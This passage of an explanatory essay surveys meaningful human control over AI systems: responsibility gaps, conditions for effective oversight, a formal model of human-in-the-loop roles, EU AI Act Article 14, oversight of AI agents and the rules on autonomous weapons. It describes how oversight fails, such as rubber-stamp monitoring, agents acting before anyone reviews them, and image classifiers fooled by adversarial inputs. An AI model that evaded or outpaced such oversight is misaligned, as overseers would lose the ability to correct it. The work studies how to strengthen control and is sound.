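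A drunk driver has a control gap because drink makes him worse at noticing and reacting to reasons, which exposes others to an unacceptable risk. A careful, sober driver may have an accident just as terrible if the sun shines in her eyes, but the risk she posed was acceptable. The acceptable risk may be lower for machines, since we forgive some failings as part of being human.

The people who make a machine's operation possible, including designers, manufacturers and regulators, have a duty to close its control gap. A regulator might, for example, keep drones away from built-up areas. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks list four ways to close a gap: making the artificial agent a moral agent, providing meaningful human control, safety engineering, and social control. People have to judge a system's limits beforehand, when they decide which risks to accept, but someone has to judge them during use only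 if human control is the option chosen.

Suppose the X-ray tool always misses pneumonia behind a rare implant. If the tool only sets the order of the queue, a patient with the implant may wait somewhat longer, and the hospital might reasonably accept that risk. If the hospital uses the tool to send patients home, the same weakness could kill a patient with the implant, and the hospital would need to close this control gap. It could have a doctor check every patient, or use software that reliably detects implants and sends those X-rays to the doctor.

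It is hard to say how much risk is acceptable. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks count an accident as within the acceptable range if nobody deserves blame for it. This helps with drivers, because people have long experience of deciding when to blame them. They have much less experience with machines, so people who disagree about acceptable risk will also disagree about whether a machine has a control gap.

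Knowing that a risk was acceptable may also be little comfort to the person harmed. *Reactive Attitudes and AI-Agents* considers how victims can make sense of what has happened to them. "Reactive attitudes" are responses, such as resentment and gratitude, towards those who treat us badly or well. *Responsibility gaps and technology* (2025) argues that the debate about AI repeats an older one about how much these attitudes should matter to a theory of responsibility. If that is right, better technology won't settle the debate about AI.

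In *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be*, Veluwenkamp (2025) divides the idea of a responsibility gap in two. In an epistemic responsibility gap, it is hard to find out who is to blame. In a control misalignment, control is not distributed as it should be. The two are likely to need different remedies. Good records might show which engineer approved a faulty update, but they wouldn't give the doctor on duty the power to overrule it.

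Defenders of tracking maintain that the original problem is real. *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* describes gaps in several forms of responsibility. It rejects "deflationism", its term for attempts to dismiss these gaps as a false problem, along with fatalism about them and the hope that a new law or technical tool will close them all. It recommends designing whole systems, including the people and institutions in them, for meaningful human control.

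The two sides may be closer in practice than they sound. Denying that responsibility gaps exist doesn't settle when to judge a system's limits or make control unnecessary. Veluwenkamp notes that even without gaps, we would want to make sure the right person has control.

### What is the control for?

People disagree partly because they want human control for different purposes, which can require different arrangements. If the purpose is safety, an organisation should put a person wherever she prevents the most harm, and only evidence can show where that is. If software turned out to be better than tired doctors at rejecting unsuitable X-rays, safety alone would give no reason to have a doctor judge the tool's limits during use, though somebody would still have to compare the software with the doctors beforehand.

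If the purpose is to have someone who answers for the result, more people could fill that role. A hospital could make its head of radiology responsible for the tool, as long as the assignment is clear and she knows enough to be fairly held responsible. She would have to judge the tool's limits before approving it, but wouldn't need to see each patient.

Some people demand more, on grounds of dignity. They think it is wrong for a machine to kill a human being, even if it makes no mistakes. They want a person to make the final decision each time, so an approval given months earlier would not be enough. But that person only has to judge whether to kill, and could rely on someone else's view of what the weapon can do.

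Control can also serve consent and democratic participation. A prisoner whom software rates as likely to reoffend may want to challenge the rating before a parole board. He needs to know what the software took into account, and someone has to listen when he says that the software doesn't fit his case. In effect, he is asking that person to judge, while the software is in use, whether it has reached its limits, and he may be the first to notice that it has.

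Finally, an institution may want human control because it makes people trust the institution. The appearance of control might be enough for that. For example, a person behind the wheel of a self-driving car might reassure people without making the car any safer. Nobody in this arrangement has to judge any limits. But the word "meaningful" was meant to exclude such arrangements, and the trust may not last once people find out the control isn't real.

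A form of human control that serves one purpose can undermine another. For example, a hospital might add a reviewer so that someone is accountable for each result, then find that she wrongly overrules the tool more often than she corrects it. The demand for "meaningful human control" is therefore incomplete until someone says what the control is for.

### Doubts about AI weapons

In *Autonomous weapons systems, Artificial Intelligence and the problem of meaningful human control*, Schwarz treats moral responsibility for killing as the purpose of human control, and she doubts that people can have enough control over AI weapons for that. She argues that operators work inside a network of sensors, software and screens, which affects what they notice and which choices they see. She therefore rejects the picture of a weapon as a tool that does nothing until its user decides. One of her examples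 is the US Army's ATLAS programme, which aimed to let the crews of ground vehicles find and engage targets three times faster than they could by hand. A person still decides whether to fire, but the crew chooses from a list of "objects of interest" compiled by the software.

Schwarz groups the obstacles to control into limits on thinking, knowledge and time. Training might reduce automation bias, but frequent software updates can change a system before its operators have learned how it behaves.

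Operators also know less about a machine than about a person. If a commander gave an order that seemed to single out people with darker skin, an operator might know enough about his background and prejudices to challenge it. She would find it much harder to recognise a similar bias in a system whose training data she has never seen. Even after a failure, the cause can be hard to find. Schwarz gives the example of the 2010 crash, when trading programs wiped 600 points off the Dow Jones index within minutes and it took years to work out why.

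Time pressure makes both problems worse, because an operator with only seconds to react can't look for contrary evidence or find out how the system reached its answer.

This is a strong argument against relying on an operator to judge a weapon's limits during use. It is weaker against relying on commanders to judge them beforehand, because commanders have more time to think and can restrict where and for how long the weapon operates. But Schwarz's point about knowledge applies to them too. If nobody can predict how a system will behave in a changing environment, a commander with a week to decide is not much better off than an operator with three seconds. How predictable a system is depends on the weapon and the place. A gun that fires only at incoming missiles over open sea is easier to predict than a drone that looks for fighters in a city.

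Schwarz also worries that people who leave such decisions to machines will lose the skill of making them. She still sees some use for meaningful human control as a legal concept, because it can preserve a minimum of human involvement and counter the idea that full autonomy is inevitable. But a legal minimum wouldn't give operators the knowledge or time they lack. If nobody can judge a weapon's limits during use or predict them well enough beforehand, and no engineering can make up for this, its makers and commanders can avoid a control gap only by not using it.

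## What must the people in charge know and be able to do?

To keep control of an AI system, an organisation has to decide who will be in charge of it, what those people need to learn and what power to give them. The tracking and tracing conditions don't settle most of these questions, so Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues tried to turn the conditions into four requirements that engineers and managers could use. One, the moral operational design domain, covers where a system can work and where it ought to. The other three concern the people who have to keep the system inside that domain.

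They apply all four to the software that scores recorded job interviews. The employer writes the questions in advance. The software estimates traits such as creativity and conscientiousness and turns them into a score. The employer sets a pass mark, and the software lists the candidates who go through to the next round. Candidates never see their scores, and nobody explains to them or to the employer how the software calculated the scores. The employer likes the system partly because it no longer has to hire extra staff to screen applicants.

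### What counts as a good candidate?

The first of the three further requirements is that people and machines have compatible "representations" of the task, the setting and each other's abilities. A person's representation is her mental picture of how things work, which she uses to predict what will happen next. A machine's may be only a stored pattern. If a driver believes the car is steering, and the car's software treats the driver as steering, nobody steers because their representations are incompatible.

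In hiring, the most important representation is of what competence means. A call-centre manager may think of teamwork as covering for absent colleagues, while a candidate thinks of it as speaking up in meetings. The software has only found which expressions and phrases were common among employees with good performance reviews. If managers gave good reviews to people who agreed with them, the software may give high scores to agreeable candidates, and the employer will believe it is getting good team members.

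Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues suggest explaining scores in terms of the particular job, partly so that designers can find such a mismatch before anyone uses the system. They admit that people can dispute what a soft skill means and that its meaning varies from job to job. Explanations can therefore reveal a disagreement about what teamwork is, but somebody still has to decide what it should mean for this vacancy.

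The machine's designers also have to allow for people's weaknesses. If recruiters tend to rely too much on a score, for example, the software could hide it until they have watched the interview and written down their own view.

### Ability, authority and responsibility

The next requirement is a rule about proportion, which Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues take from earlier research on people and machines:

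ability ≥ authority ≥ responsibility

Ability includes skill, information, tools and time. Authority is what someone is allowed to do to control the system. Nobody should have authority over a task they can't perform, or be responsible for something they had no authority to change.

The interview software makes it easy to break this rule. A manager may have the final say over who gets the job, but if she signs the list without watching any interviews, she can't tell a good score from a bad one. If the scores reach her only after the selection is over, she can't do anything about them. Candidates also lack ability, because without feedback they can't correct the software's assessment of them.

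The employer could restore the proportion by giving the manager recordings, explanations and time, or by making her less responsible, which would cost less. But if every organisation involved made all its staff less responsible, nobody would be responsible for the result. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues try to prevent this by requiring that everything the whole system is able and allowed to do be traced to the responsibilities of particular people, such as designers, users and managers.

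In a fatal crash in 2018, the person in charge had the authority to intervene but little ability to do so in time. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) describes how a self-driving Uber test car hit a pedestrian while an employee sat at the wheel. The employee could brake or steer at any moment, but had had nothing to do for 19 minutes. The car detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before the crash, failed to classify her correctly because Uber hadn't programmed it to recognise jaywalkers, and warned the employee with only 0.2 seconds left. The employee was partly to blame, having been looking down, allegedly at a phone, but faced all the criminal liability while Uber faced none.

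### From an outcome back to a decision

The last requirement is an explicit two-way link between what people decide and what the machine does. The forward link requires anyone who makes a morally important decision to know at the time that she is responsible for it, even if a machine carries it out. For example, a manager who raises the pass mark from 65 to 70 is rejecting everyone who scores in between, though she may feel that she is only adjusting a setting.

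The backward link lets people start from an outcome and find the decisions that led to it. If a rejected candidate complains, the employer should be able to find out who chose the training interviews, who accepted performance reviews as a measure of competence, and who set the pass mark. This is stricter than the original tracing condition, which someone's private understanding could satisfy, because people must record their decisions so that others can inspect them. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues expect this to be difficult when many people and several connected technologies contribute to one result.

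Oversight requires records that include the relevant facts. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) argues that a bare log may satisfy part of a legal duty to keep records and still be useless for oversight. Someone who reads only "score 68, not selected" can't tell why the pass mark was 70 or whether anyone had looked at the interview.

Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues consider all four requirements necessary but not sufficient. An employer could meet them all and still set out to hire unfairly. Each requirement is also a matter of degree, and the researchers don't say how much is enough, because they think working that out requires studying the particular setting closely.

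### What makes an overseer effective?

A person may have a suitable role on paper and still be bad at it. Sterz and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, hold that someone oversees a system effectively if and only if she meets four conditions:

- Causal power: she can change what the system does or what follows from it.
- Epistemic access: she knows enough about the system, the situation and the effects of stepping in.
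- Self-control: she can pay attention and act on her own judgement.
- Fitting intentions: she is willing to make the effort that her role requires.

The 2019 fire at Notre-Dame in Paris shows how several of these can fail together. Chiodo and colleagues use it as an example, although no AI was involved. The alarm sent the word "fire" to a monitoring office without the exact location. The employee on duty was working alone on his third day. The guard he sent to check climbed to the attic of the building next door. The employee then phoned his manager instead of the fire brigade, and at first couldn't reach him. More than half an hour passed between the first alarm and the call to the fire brigade.

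The employee clearly lacked epistemic access. His causal power was limited because French alarms don't call the fire brigade automatically, although he presumably could have phoned it himself. Chiodo and colleagues think he may have lacked the courage, which would be a failure of self-control. Nothing suggests that he had bad intentions, and better ones would not have helped him. He might have been helped by a better message and a week's training.

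In hiring, by contrast, the problem may be the overseer's intentions. A recruiter whose bonus depends on filling vacancies quickly has a reason not to look closely at the people the software rejected. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) notes that designers may be unable to stop people with conflicting interests from doing oversight badly, but could make good intentions more likely by making the work satisfying. An employer could also stop tying the recruiter's bonus to speed.

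The role can also affect how responsible people feel. *Don't blame me* (2026) reports an experiment in which people oversaw a drone that crashed. Those without a meaningful choice felt they knew less and had done less to cause the crash than those with one. They may have been right, since people without a choice do have less influence. But an employer that gives its recruiters no real choice shouldn't expect them to feel responsible for the list.

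The phrase "if and only if" makes the definition sound more exact than it is. Sterz and colleagues say that different settings require different levels of knowledge and causal power, so the same person doing the same things might be effective in one job but not in another. Someone therefore has to decide how much knowledge and causal power each job requires.

### What lies behind a score

Arthur Holland Michel is more specific about what an overseer has to know. In *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, a report for the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) on software that advises soldiers, he asks that users be able to gauge the uncertainties, assumptions and biases in an output and relate them to the decision they are making. He gives examples in an article for the website Just Security, *The Machine Got it Wrong?*

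Uncertainties are gaps in the system's information. An infrared satellite can't record an object's colour. If the colour would show whether the object is civilian or military, the user has to remember that this information is missing. Training data can also create uncertainty. If a system distinguishes people with guns from people without them, its training data may not include a child holding a stick.

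An AI system relies on assumptions to turn data into information. A programmer might write a rule that treats anything approaching at more than 300 knots as a possible threat, and a learning system might learn the same rule from examples. Commercial aircraft also fly that fast, so the rule is dangerous in airspace they share with military aircraft. Holland Michel also cites reports that systems used in Gaza treated frequent changes of phone number as one sign that a person was a fighter. Civilians there often changed numbers because they had lost their phones or their service.

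Biases are systematic differences between the world people built a system for and the world they use it in. A system that identifies threats by looking for guns will be biased against farmers who carry guns to protect their animals. Holland Michel thinks no system can be free of bias in every setting, so people can at best restrict each system to settings where its biases matter less.

The same questions apply to a candidate who scores 68 when the pass mark is 70. The recruiter might ask whether a better microphone would have added two points, and how many of the employees in the training interviews had the candidate's accent. She might also doubt that good performance reviews show competence. Since the software learned only from people the company had already hired, it may be biased against anyone unlike them. An uncertainty of a few points could change the result for this candidate, but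 not for one who scored 95. Even if the provider lists the uncertainty in its instructions, someone has to look at the case to tell whether it matters there.

Holland Michel also claims that AI systems fail only if they have been hacked or have a technical malfunction, because otherwise they do what their code and training make them do. An engineer could fairly object that a system that mistakes a stick for a gun has failed at its task. His claim makes more sense as a point about law, since, unlike a person, a machine can't break the law. But he grants that an operator isn't fully to blame if nobody told her about a faulty assumption, and he doubts that designers or leaders would be held to account instead.

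He expects all this to get harder for users as systems become more complex. One system may combine several analyses that people used to do separately, until the human's only role is "approving or negating" a plan. The ICRC suggests letting users check an output against another source and giving them time to think, but neither measure helps much if the user can't change the plan.

### Accept or reject

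Chiodo and colleagues use an idea from the theory of computation to examine how much someone can contribute if all she can do is accept or reject. They treat the person as an "oracle", an outside source that a program can query and whose answer it then uses. A query counts as real only if the answer can lead the program to at least two different outputs, and stopping with no output doesn't count as one of them.

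Write *x* for the case, *g* for the machine's calculation and *h* for the person's answer. There are then three main ways to involve her:

- In trivial monitoring, the program asks no real questions. Its output is *g*(*x*) whatever she thinks, unless she stops it.
- In an endpoint action, the program finishes its work, asks one real question and gives her answer as the output. The result is *h*(*g*(*x*)).
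- In an involved interaction, the program asks more than one real question, with no limit on the number fixed in advance, and each question can depend on her earlier answers.

In mathematical terms, trivial monitoring corresponds to a total function, which gives an output for every input without any help. The other two are reductions, in which a program solves one problem by using an oracle, something that can solve another problem. An endpoint action is a many-one reduction, which uses the oracle once, at the end, while an involved interaction is a Turing reduction, which can use it repeatedly.

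Chiodo and colleagues illustrate the types with a route planner. A driver who is given one route and can only accept or reject it is a trivial monitor. If the planner offers a fast route and a cheap one, her choice is an endpoint action. If she instead says she wants to visit her sister, the planner might ask when she has to arrive and what she is bringing, and then suggest the train.

In theory, a program could replace a fixed list of questions with one big question at the end. But 20 yes-or-no questions have more than a million possible combinations of answers, and nobody could choose from a list that long. The mathematics therefore measures how much a person could affect the result, but gives little indication of whether she could handle the choices.

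By this analysis, a recruiter who can only accept or discard the software's list is a trivial monitor, in much the same position as the soldier who fires whenever a lamp comes on. She can't add a candidate the software wrongly left out, and any list she approves is the one it would have produced without her.

The word "trivial" makes some vetoes sound less important than they are, though. Stopping a weapon can save lives, and Chiodo and colleagues accept that a person who can only stop a system may have a crucial role in safety. The classification also depends on what happens after a refusal. Suppose the software proposes to reject one candidate and the recruiter clicks "no". If the candidate then gets an interview, the click has decided between two results and is an endpoint action. If "no" only closes the program, the recruiter is a trivial monitor, even though the screen could look the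 same in both cases.

A person can also have a real choice and not use it. In the SCHUFA case of 2023, the European Union's Court of Justice treated a credit score as a solely automated decision where a lender relied heavily on it. Chiodo and colleagues say the arrangement looked like an endpoint action but was trivial monitoring, because the person at the lender considered only the score. They admit that such arrangements are hard to detect from outside, since a program could prompt someone to answer pointless questions, such as what one plus one is, or sensible questions whose answers it doesn't use.

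They prefer involved interaction because it gives people more chances to notice mistakes and bring in their own values. But they argue that it has an unavoidable drawback, because after many rounds it may be impossible to tell whether the person or the program caused a mistake, even with a complete log. If this is right, giving a recruiter more influence would weaken the backward link that Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues require.

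"Unavoidable" seems too strong. The argument equates predicting what a process will do with explaining what it did, but people can study a recorded chess game that nobody could have predicted. With a good log, an investigator could rerun the program with one of the recruiter's answers changed. Part of the difficulty would remain, because the recruiter's later answers might have changed too, and rerunning the program would not show how.

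### People further from the machine

The recruiter depends on people who never use the software. *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* (Calvert, 2025) arranges the people and things involved by how directly they affect a system. The technology itself, its user and anyone who supervises it remotely are closest. The designers, the people who train users, and the surroundings in which the system works come next. Governments, regulators and society at large are furthest away.

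Calvert derives nine principles from research on weapons, vehicles and healthcare. Besides tracking and tracing, they include involving a broad range of people in the design, making clear how user and machine share the work, and having a backup in case one safeguard fails. An organisation applies them by first listing the parts of its system. It then works out how the people and machines close to the operation can control it, and how people further away can. Next it follows the chain of control from each person to the machine, checking what each person knows and can do. Finally it checks whether the system responds to the right human reasons, which Calvert finds the hardest part to fit into a general framework.

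For the interview software, this exercise might reveal that the vendor can change the scoring overnight and that nobody is responsible for telling the recruiters. It might also show that a regulator has powers the employer lacks. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) provides a template for recording each overseer's abilities, authority and responsibility. In its healthcare example, regulators can order retraining, restrict a system's use or withdraw its certification.

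Calvert's framework also covers how control changes over time. Users learn from experience and training, while systems learn from new data or receive updates. Calvert expects both kinds of learning to improve control, but they can also reduce it. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues warn that drivers may lose skill when a car does most of the driving, or drive faster because the car helps them steer. An update that improves the interview software could make a recruiter's knowledge of its weaknesses outdated. The framework helps an organisation find such problems, but Calvert built it from published research and hasn't shown that using it improves control.

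### What Article 14 requires

The EU's AI Act turns some of these requirements into law. Under Article 14, as the European Commission's *Article 14* page sets out, providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them. According to the Act's text, the overseers must be able to do five things, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

1. understand the system's relevant capacities and limitations, and monitor how it works;
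2. stay aware of automation bias;
3. interpret the output correctly;
4. decide "in any particular situation" not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output;
5. intervene or stop the system so that it halts in a safe state.

Understanding the system and interpreting its output correspond to epistemic access. The instructions for use that Article 13 requires should help with both, but a recruiter also needs to know about the candidate. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) turns Article 14 into questions for employers, including what information the overseer gets in each case. In the interview example, that information is a list of names.

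Staying aware of automation bias is closest to self-control, but it is a weaker requirement. A tired recruiter may know that people trust scores too much and still trust the score in front of them. It takes experiments to find out whether warnings and training change what overseers do.

The Act comes closest to requiring judgement where it requires that people be able to override an output in a particular situation. The interview software must let someone set aside a score because of something the provider never foresaw, such as a candidate's recent stroke, which has affected the movement of her face. A stop button can prevent further harm, but a recruiter who has only a stop button is a trivial monitor. It is also unclear what a "safe state" would be, since stopping the software does not reverse the rejections it has already made.

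Nothing on the list requires the overseer to have fitting intentions. Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, but it doesn't require those people to be willing to use them. For systems that identify people from biometric data such as their faces, Article 14(5) adds that at least two competent people must separately confirm an identification before the deployer acts on it. The law may waive this check for policing, migration, border control and asylum where it considers the check disproportionate, although a mistaken identification can do great harm in any of these areas.

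These duties, like the Act's others for high-risk systems, will not apply to hiring until December 2027, or to AI in medical devices until August 2028. But Chiodo and colleagues explain that European data protection law already generally prohibits solely automated decisions with legal or similar effects on people, including in online recruitment. An employer that lets software reject candidates without anyone checking may therefore already be breaking the law.

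Lawyers and philosophers disagree about how closely the overseer must be involved. Chiodo and colleagues want the law to require at least endpoint actions and ideally involved interaction. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) defines an overseer as someone prepared and able to step in to reduce risks, but not needed for the system's ordinary decisions. On this view, someone who clicks "approve" on every case without thinking isn't an overseer, and may protect people less than a well-prepared supervisor who doesn't approve individual cases at all. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) likewise reads Article 14 as requiring that a human be able to override the system, but not that a human be present.

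The supervisor seems the better choice for reducing risk, because a recruiter with 2,000 applications will probably stop considering them carefully long before the last one. But a supervisor who looks at a sample of cases can't give individual consideration to every candidate who wants it. Article 14's stated purpose is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, which fits the supervisor's role better than the recruiter's.

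The Act may also make overseers responsible for too much. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) reports a legal scholar's warning that an overseer could become a "liability sponge", taking the blame for failures she could not realistically have prevented, much as the Uber employee did. The rule that responsibility must not exceed authority would forbid this, but Article 14's list of tasks does not.

AI agents, which carry out a series of actions on their own, make oversight even harder. An agent might search for candidates, write to them and book interviews before a recruiter has read anything. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) argues that Article 14 assumes a kind of control that is hard to establish over such systems. *AI Agents Under EU Law* recommends that an agent ask for confirmation before high-impact actions and let people undo actions where possible. While one action waits for approval, the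 agent could carry on with others that don't depend on it, so that companies are less tempted to cut back on approvals.

People could also do more of the work beforehand. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) proposes a repeating cycle in which people specify what an agent may do, let it run and inspect the results. The paper suggests that this could be the deployer's duty under Article 26. The cycle may be the only practical way to oversee a fast agent. But it relies on written limits for cases that nobody has seen yet, so someone has to decide which cases the agent should refer back to a person.

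### Who settles what, and when?

For the interview software, the work divides roughly as follows between the provider, the employer and the recruiter. Nobody can fill in the last column in advance, because it concerns candidates who haven't applied yet.

| | Provider, at design | Employer, at deployment | Recruiter, during use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits | Which jobs, languages and kinds of candidate the tests cover, and what the software should never score | Whether its own vacancies and applicants fall within those limits | Whether this candidate does |
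| Meaning of the score | What the score measures, how uncertain it is and which assumptions it rests on | What competence means for each vacancy, and whether the score reflects it | How much weight the score deserves in this case |
| Power to change the result | How users can question, change or reverse a result, as well as stop the software | Who may overrule a score, and how much time and training they get | Whether to accept the result, change it or do without the software |
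| Responsibility | Who answers for the training data and the design | Who answers for choosing the software and setting the pass mark | Who made this decision, and for what reasons |
| Changes | Which updates need new tests | When to retrain staff and review the limits | Which surprising cases to report |

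## How do the rules for AI in war define human control?

An army divides the decisions about an autonomous weapon among several people. Engineers test the weapon, a commander decides where and when to use it, and an operator may watch it work, but nobody has to approve each strike. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains that the person who uses the weapon may not know exactly what it will hit, or when and where.

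Governments have argued for more than ten years about how to regulate autonomous weapons, and they have had trouble even agreeing on which weapons they mean. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2021), in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, compare two definitions. British military doctrine reserved the word "autonomous" for weapons that understand what a commander intends. No such weapon exists, and nobody knows when one might, so this definition leaves nothing to regulate yet. The American definition covers any weapon that selects and engages targets by itself once activated. That includes Iron Dome, the Israeli system that shoots down rockets, and arguably landmines, so it groups harmless kinds of autonomy with dangerous ones. Amoroso and Tamburrini therefore prefer to ask how much human control each weapon needs.

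### What the human is there to do

They begin with the reasons for wanting a human at all, and find three jobs for that person.

One role of the person overseeing a weapon is to be a "fail-safe actor", who stops it from hitting civilians if it malfunctions. Researchers trying to fool image-recognition systems have made them mistake school buses for ostriches and turtles for rifles, which people hardly ever do. So even if a weapon made fewer mistakes than soldiers on average, a person working with it might prevent some of its mistakes. This helps only if she has time to check and doesn't add more mistakes than she prevents.

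The human in control also has to be an "accountability attractor", someone a court could convict if the weapon did something that would be a war crime if a soldier did it. Amoroso and Tamburrini take up Johannes Himmelreich's account of a commander's control, which resembles Nozick's conditions for knowledge. She controls an outcome if she can give an order such that, in all relevantly similar situations, the outcome would follow if she gave it and would not if she didn't. To know that she has this control, she has to know that the real battlefield resembles her picture of it. In a crowded city with several armed groups and their machines, she can't be confident of that. If the weapon then kills civilians, she and its engineers can offer the excuses that lead to a responsibility gap.

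The philosopher Susanne Burri answers that a conscientious commander uses the weapon only where she can tell that its attacks will be permissible, and that she is responsible for the result if she uses it anywhere else. This seems right as a moral claim, since launching a weapon one can't assess is itself a fault. But a court that needs proof of intent or knowledge may still be unable to convict a commander who was only reckless. Amoroso and Tamburrini also reject the suggestion that the commander's state could pay for the damage instead, because compensation repairs the loss without declaring, as punishment does, that what she did was wrong.

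The remaining job is to be a "moral agency enactor", who makes sure that a machine doesn't make decisions about people's lives. Burri objects that a robot attacking an enemy soldier is no more disrespectful than a lion hunting its prey. Amoroso and Tamburrini reply that she reduces the decision to a check on whether the target is legitimate. A soldier who finds an enemy asleep may be allowed to shoot him and still decide not to. Improving the sensors won't settle whether a person is wronged when nobody has made that choice about him, because that is a moral question.

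### Different control for different weapons

These jobs don't all require a person in the same place. A commander who plans an attack carefully may be accountable for it, but she can't stop a malfunction if she has gone to bed. And nobody's dignity is at stake when a gun shoots down an incoming shell. Amoroso and Tamburrini therefore reject any single standard for all weapons. They adapt a scale by the roboticist Noel Sharkey, which runs from most to least human control:

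1. A person selects the target and starts the attack.
2. A program suggests several targets and a person chooses among them.
3. A program selects a target and a person must approve it.
4. A program selects and attacks targets while a person watches and can stop it.
5. A program selects and attacks targets within a mission that people set beforehand, and nobody is involved after that.

By default, every weapon would need level 1 or 2. States could agree on exceptions, written as "if-then" rules about what a weapon attacks, where it operates and how it works. For example, if a weapon only defends against incoming missiles and shells in a well-structured setting, then level 4 is enough. Level 3 might be enough for a target that people chose during planning, because the operator only has to confirm that nothing important has changed. It might also be enough for attacks on people in a desert or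 on the high seas, where there are no civilians, though the operator would still have to check whether anyone was wounded or surrendering. A weapon that learns, works in a swarm or spends a long time searching would normally need more control, because its behaviour is harder to predict.

Level 5 would be forbidden, unless people had restricted the time and space so tightly that they had really chosen the target themselves. For example, an officer who fires a salvo of missiles at a particular line of tanks has chosen what to destroy, even if the missiles divide the tanks among themselves. The British Brimstone missile has a mode in which it searches a "kill box", an area the operator has marked on a map, and attacks what it finds there. The operator believes the box contains valid targets, but the missile selects them. Amoroso and Tamburrini call this a borderline case and would not make an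 exception for it. They note that an early Brimstone, which had only this mode, did not fit the British rules of engagement in Afghanistan, so the Royal Air Force had it modified to let a person pick the target with a laser.

The proposal is rightly cautious about weapons that nobody has thought of yet, but it relies on states to agree on the exceptions. Until they agreed to exempt Iron Dome, a strict reading would require a person to choose each incoming rocket for the system to hit, and a country under attack would not wait for that agreement.

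### What it takes to set a limit

Most proposals for controlling AI weapons include limits that a commander sets before launch. In September, Human Rights Watch (2026) urged states to keep a draft paragraph that mentioned restrictions on scale, type of target, time, space and number of engagements. Choosing such limits is harder than applying them, which looks easy because software can check a clock and a map.

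Suppose a commander launches a weapon that circles over an area and dives at enemy radars. Israel's Harpy NG works this way and can search for up to nine hours. The commander limits her weapon to attacking air-defence radars in a single valley, which has a village in it. She also limits it to 40 minutes and at most two strikes.

How well the restriction to radars works depends on where the enemy puts its radars, because one beside a clinic emits the same signal as one in a field. The valley was a sensible choice if its roads, empty in her photographs from this morning, are still empty at noon. The right time limit depends on how quickly things move. A radar on a lorry travelling at 30 km/h can cover 20 km in 40 minutes and 270 km in nine hours, so the longer the weapon searches, the less she can predict from what she knew at launch about where it will strike. Two strikes may do more than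 twice the harm of one if together they block the only two routes an ambulance could take into the village.

The weapon can obey all four limits and still hit the clinic. Whether 40 minutes is short enough depends on the enemy's habits, the roads and the villagers. If she copied the figure from her last operation in an empty desert, she would be applying a limit chosen for a different place.

The Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) recommends restricting autonomous weapons to "military objectives by nature", such as tanks, which would leave commanders less to decide. The law of war also lets armies attack things that have become military objectives through their location, purpose or use, such as a school that an enemy general has turned into his headquarters. Someone has to find out that the general is there and notice when he leaves. A tank is a military objective whoever is near it, and a machine can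 recognise one more easily. The restriction removes many hard cases, but some remain, because a tank's crew may be trying to surrender or the tank may be in a street full of people.

### Why proportionality resists a formula

The 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions forbids an attack on even a lawful target if the expected harm to civilians would be "excessive" in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage that the attacker anticipates. Before a commander applies this rule, known as proportionality, she must have taken all feasible precautions, such as waiting for the street to empty or using a smaller bomb.

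Software can estimate how many people a strike would kill from the size of the bomb, the strength of the walls and the number of people who usually live in the building. But no unit measures both deaths and military advantage, so the estimate doesn't show whether the harm is excessive.

Military advantage also depends on the plan and can change within hours. Suppose a strike on a bridge would probably kill four civilians living beside it. In the evening, an enemy column is about to cross the bridge and attack a town. By morning the column has crossed, and nothing else is expected to use the bridge for weeks. The expected harm to civilians is the same, but a strike that was arguably proportionate in the evening is now very hard to defend. A weapon still using the evening's value for the bridge would get this wrong, and so would a commander who hadn't heard that the column had crossed.

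The harm is also hard to define. If the bridge carries the town's water pipe, destroying it may lead to deaths from disease weeks later, which a count of the people the blast would kill leaves out.

An army could require a general's approval for any strike that would probably kill more than five civilians. This is a reasonable way to decide who must consider a strike, but it shouldn't be used to define "excessive", because killing four people to destroy one parked lorry could be excessive and killing six to stop a massacre might not be. Officers who work with such limits every day may start to treat any strike below the limit as permitted.

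A system could learn to weigh harm against advantage from commanders' past decisions, without anyone writing a formula, as a network learns to recognise pneumonia. But it would need good examples, and armies have often put less effort into finding out how many civilians a strike harmed than into finding out what it did to the enemy. A system that learned from such records would copy past commanders' estimates, including their errors. It would also have no single right answer to learn, because the legal test is what a reasonable commander would have decided with the information she had, and two reasonable commanders can disagree. That leaves open how much civilian suffering to accept and who has the authority to decide.

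### American, United Nations and Red Cross wording

The US Department of Defense issued Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomous weapons, in 2012 and revised it in January 2023. Both versions require weapons to be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The US government has explained that the appropriate level varies with the weapon and the situation, and that a person can exercise judgement by deciding how, when, where and why to use a weapon, without operating it by hand. A commander who sets an area and a time limit for a weapon may therefore satisfy the policy.

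The word "appropriate" excludes little by itself, but other parts of the directive are more specific. It requires realistic testing, and senior officials must review many autonomous weapons before the armed forces develop them and again before they use them. If a weapon can't finish an attack within the time and area that its commander and operator intended, it must stop or request the operator's input. Amoroso and Tamburrini found the 2012 version weak because high-ranking officials could override its restrictions. A weapon that failed a review one year could pass the next because the policy had changed, and another country's reviewers might use quite different criteria.

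Governments discuss these weapons at the United Nations under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that covers weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. The CCW Group of Governmental Experts spent three years on possible elements of an agreement. One of its drafts, *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2025), used the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Reaching Critical Will, which monitors the talks, reported that the chair had moved this phrase from the part on existing law to the part on duties specific to autonomous weapons. The move mattered because a state can accept a summary of its existing duties without changing anything it does.

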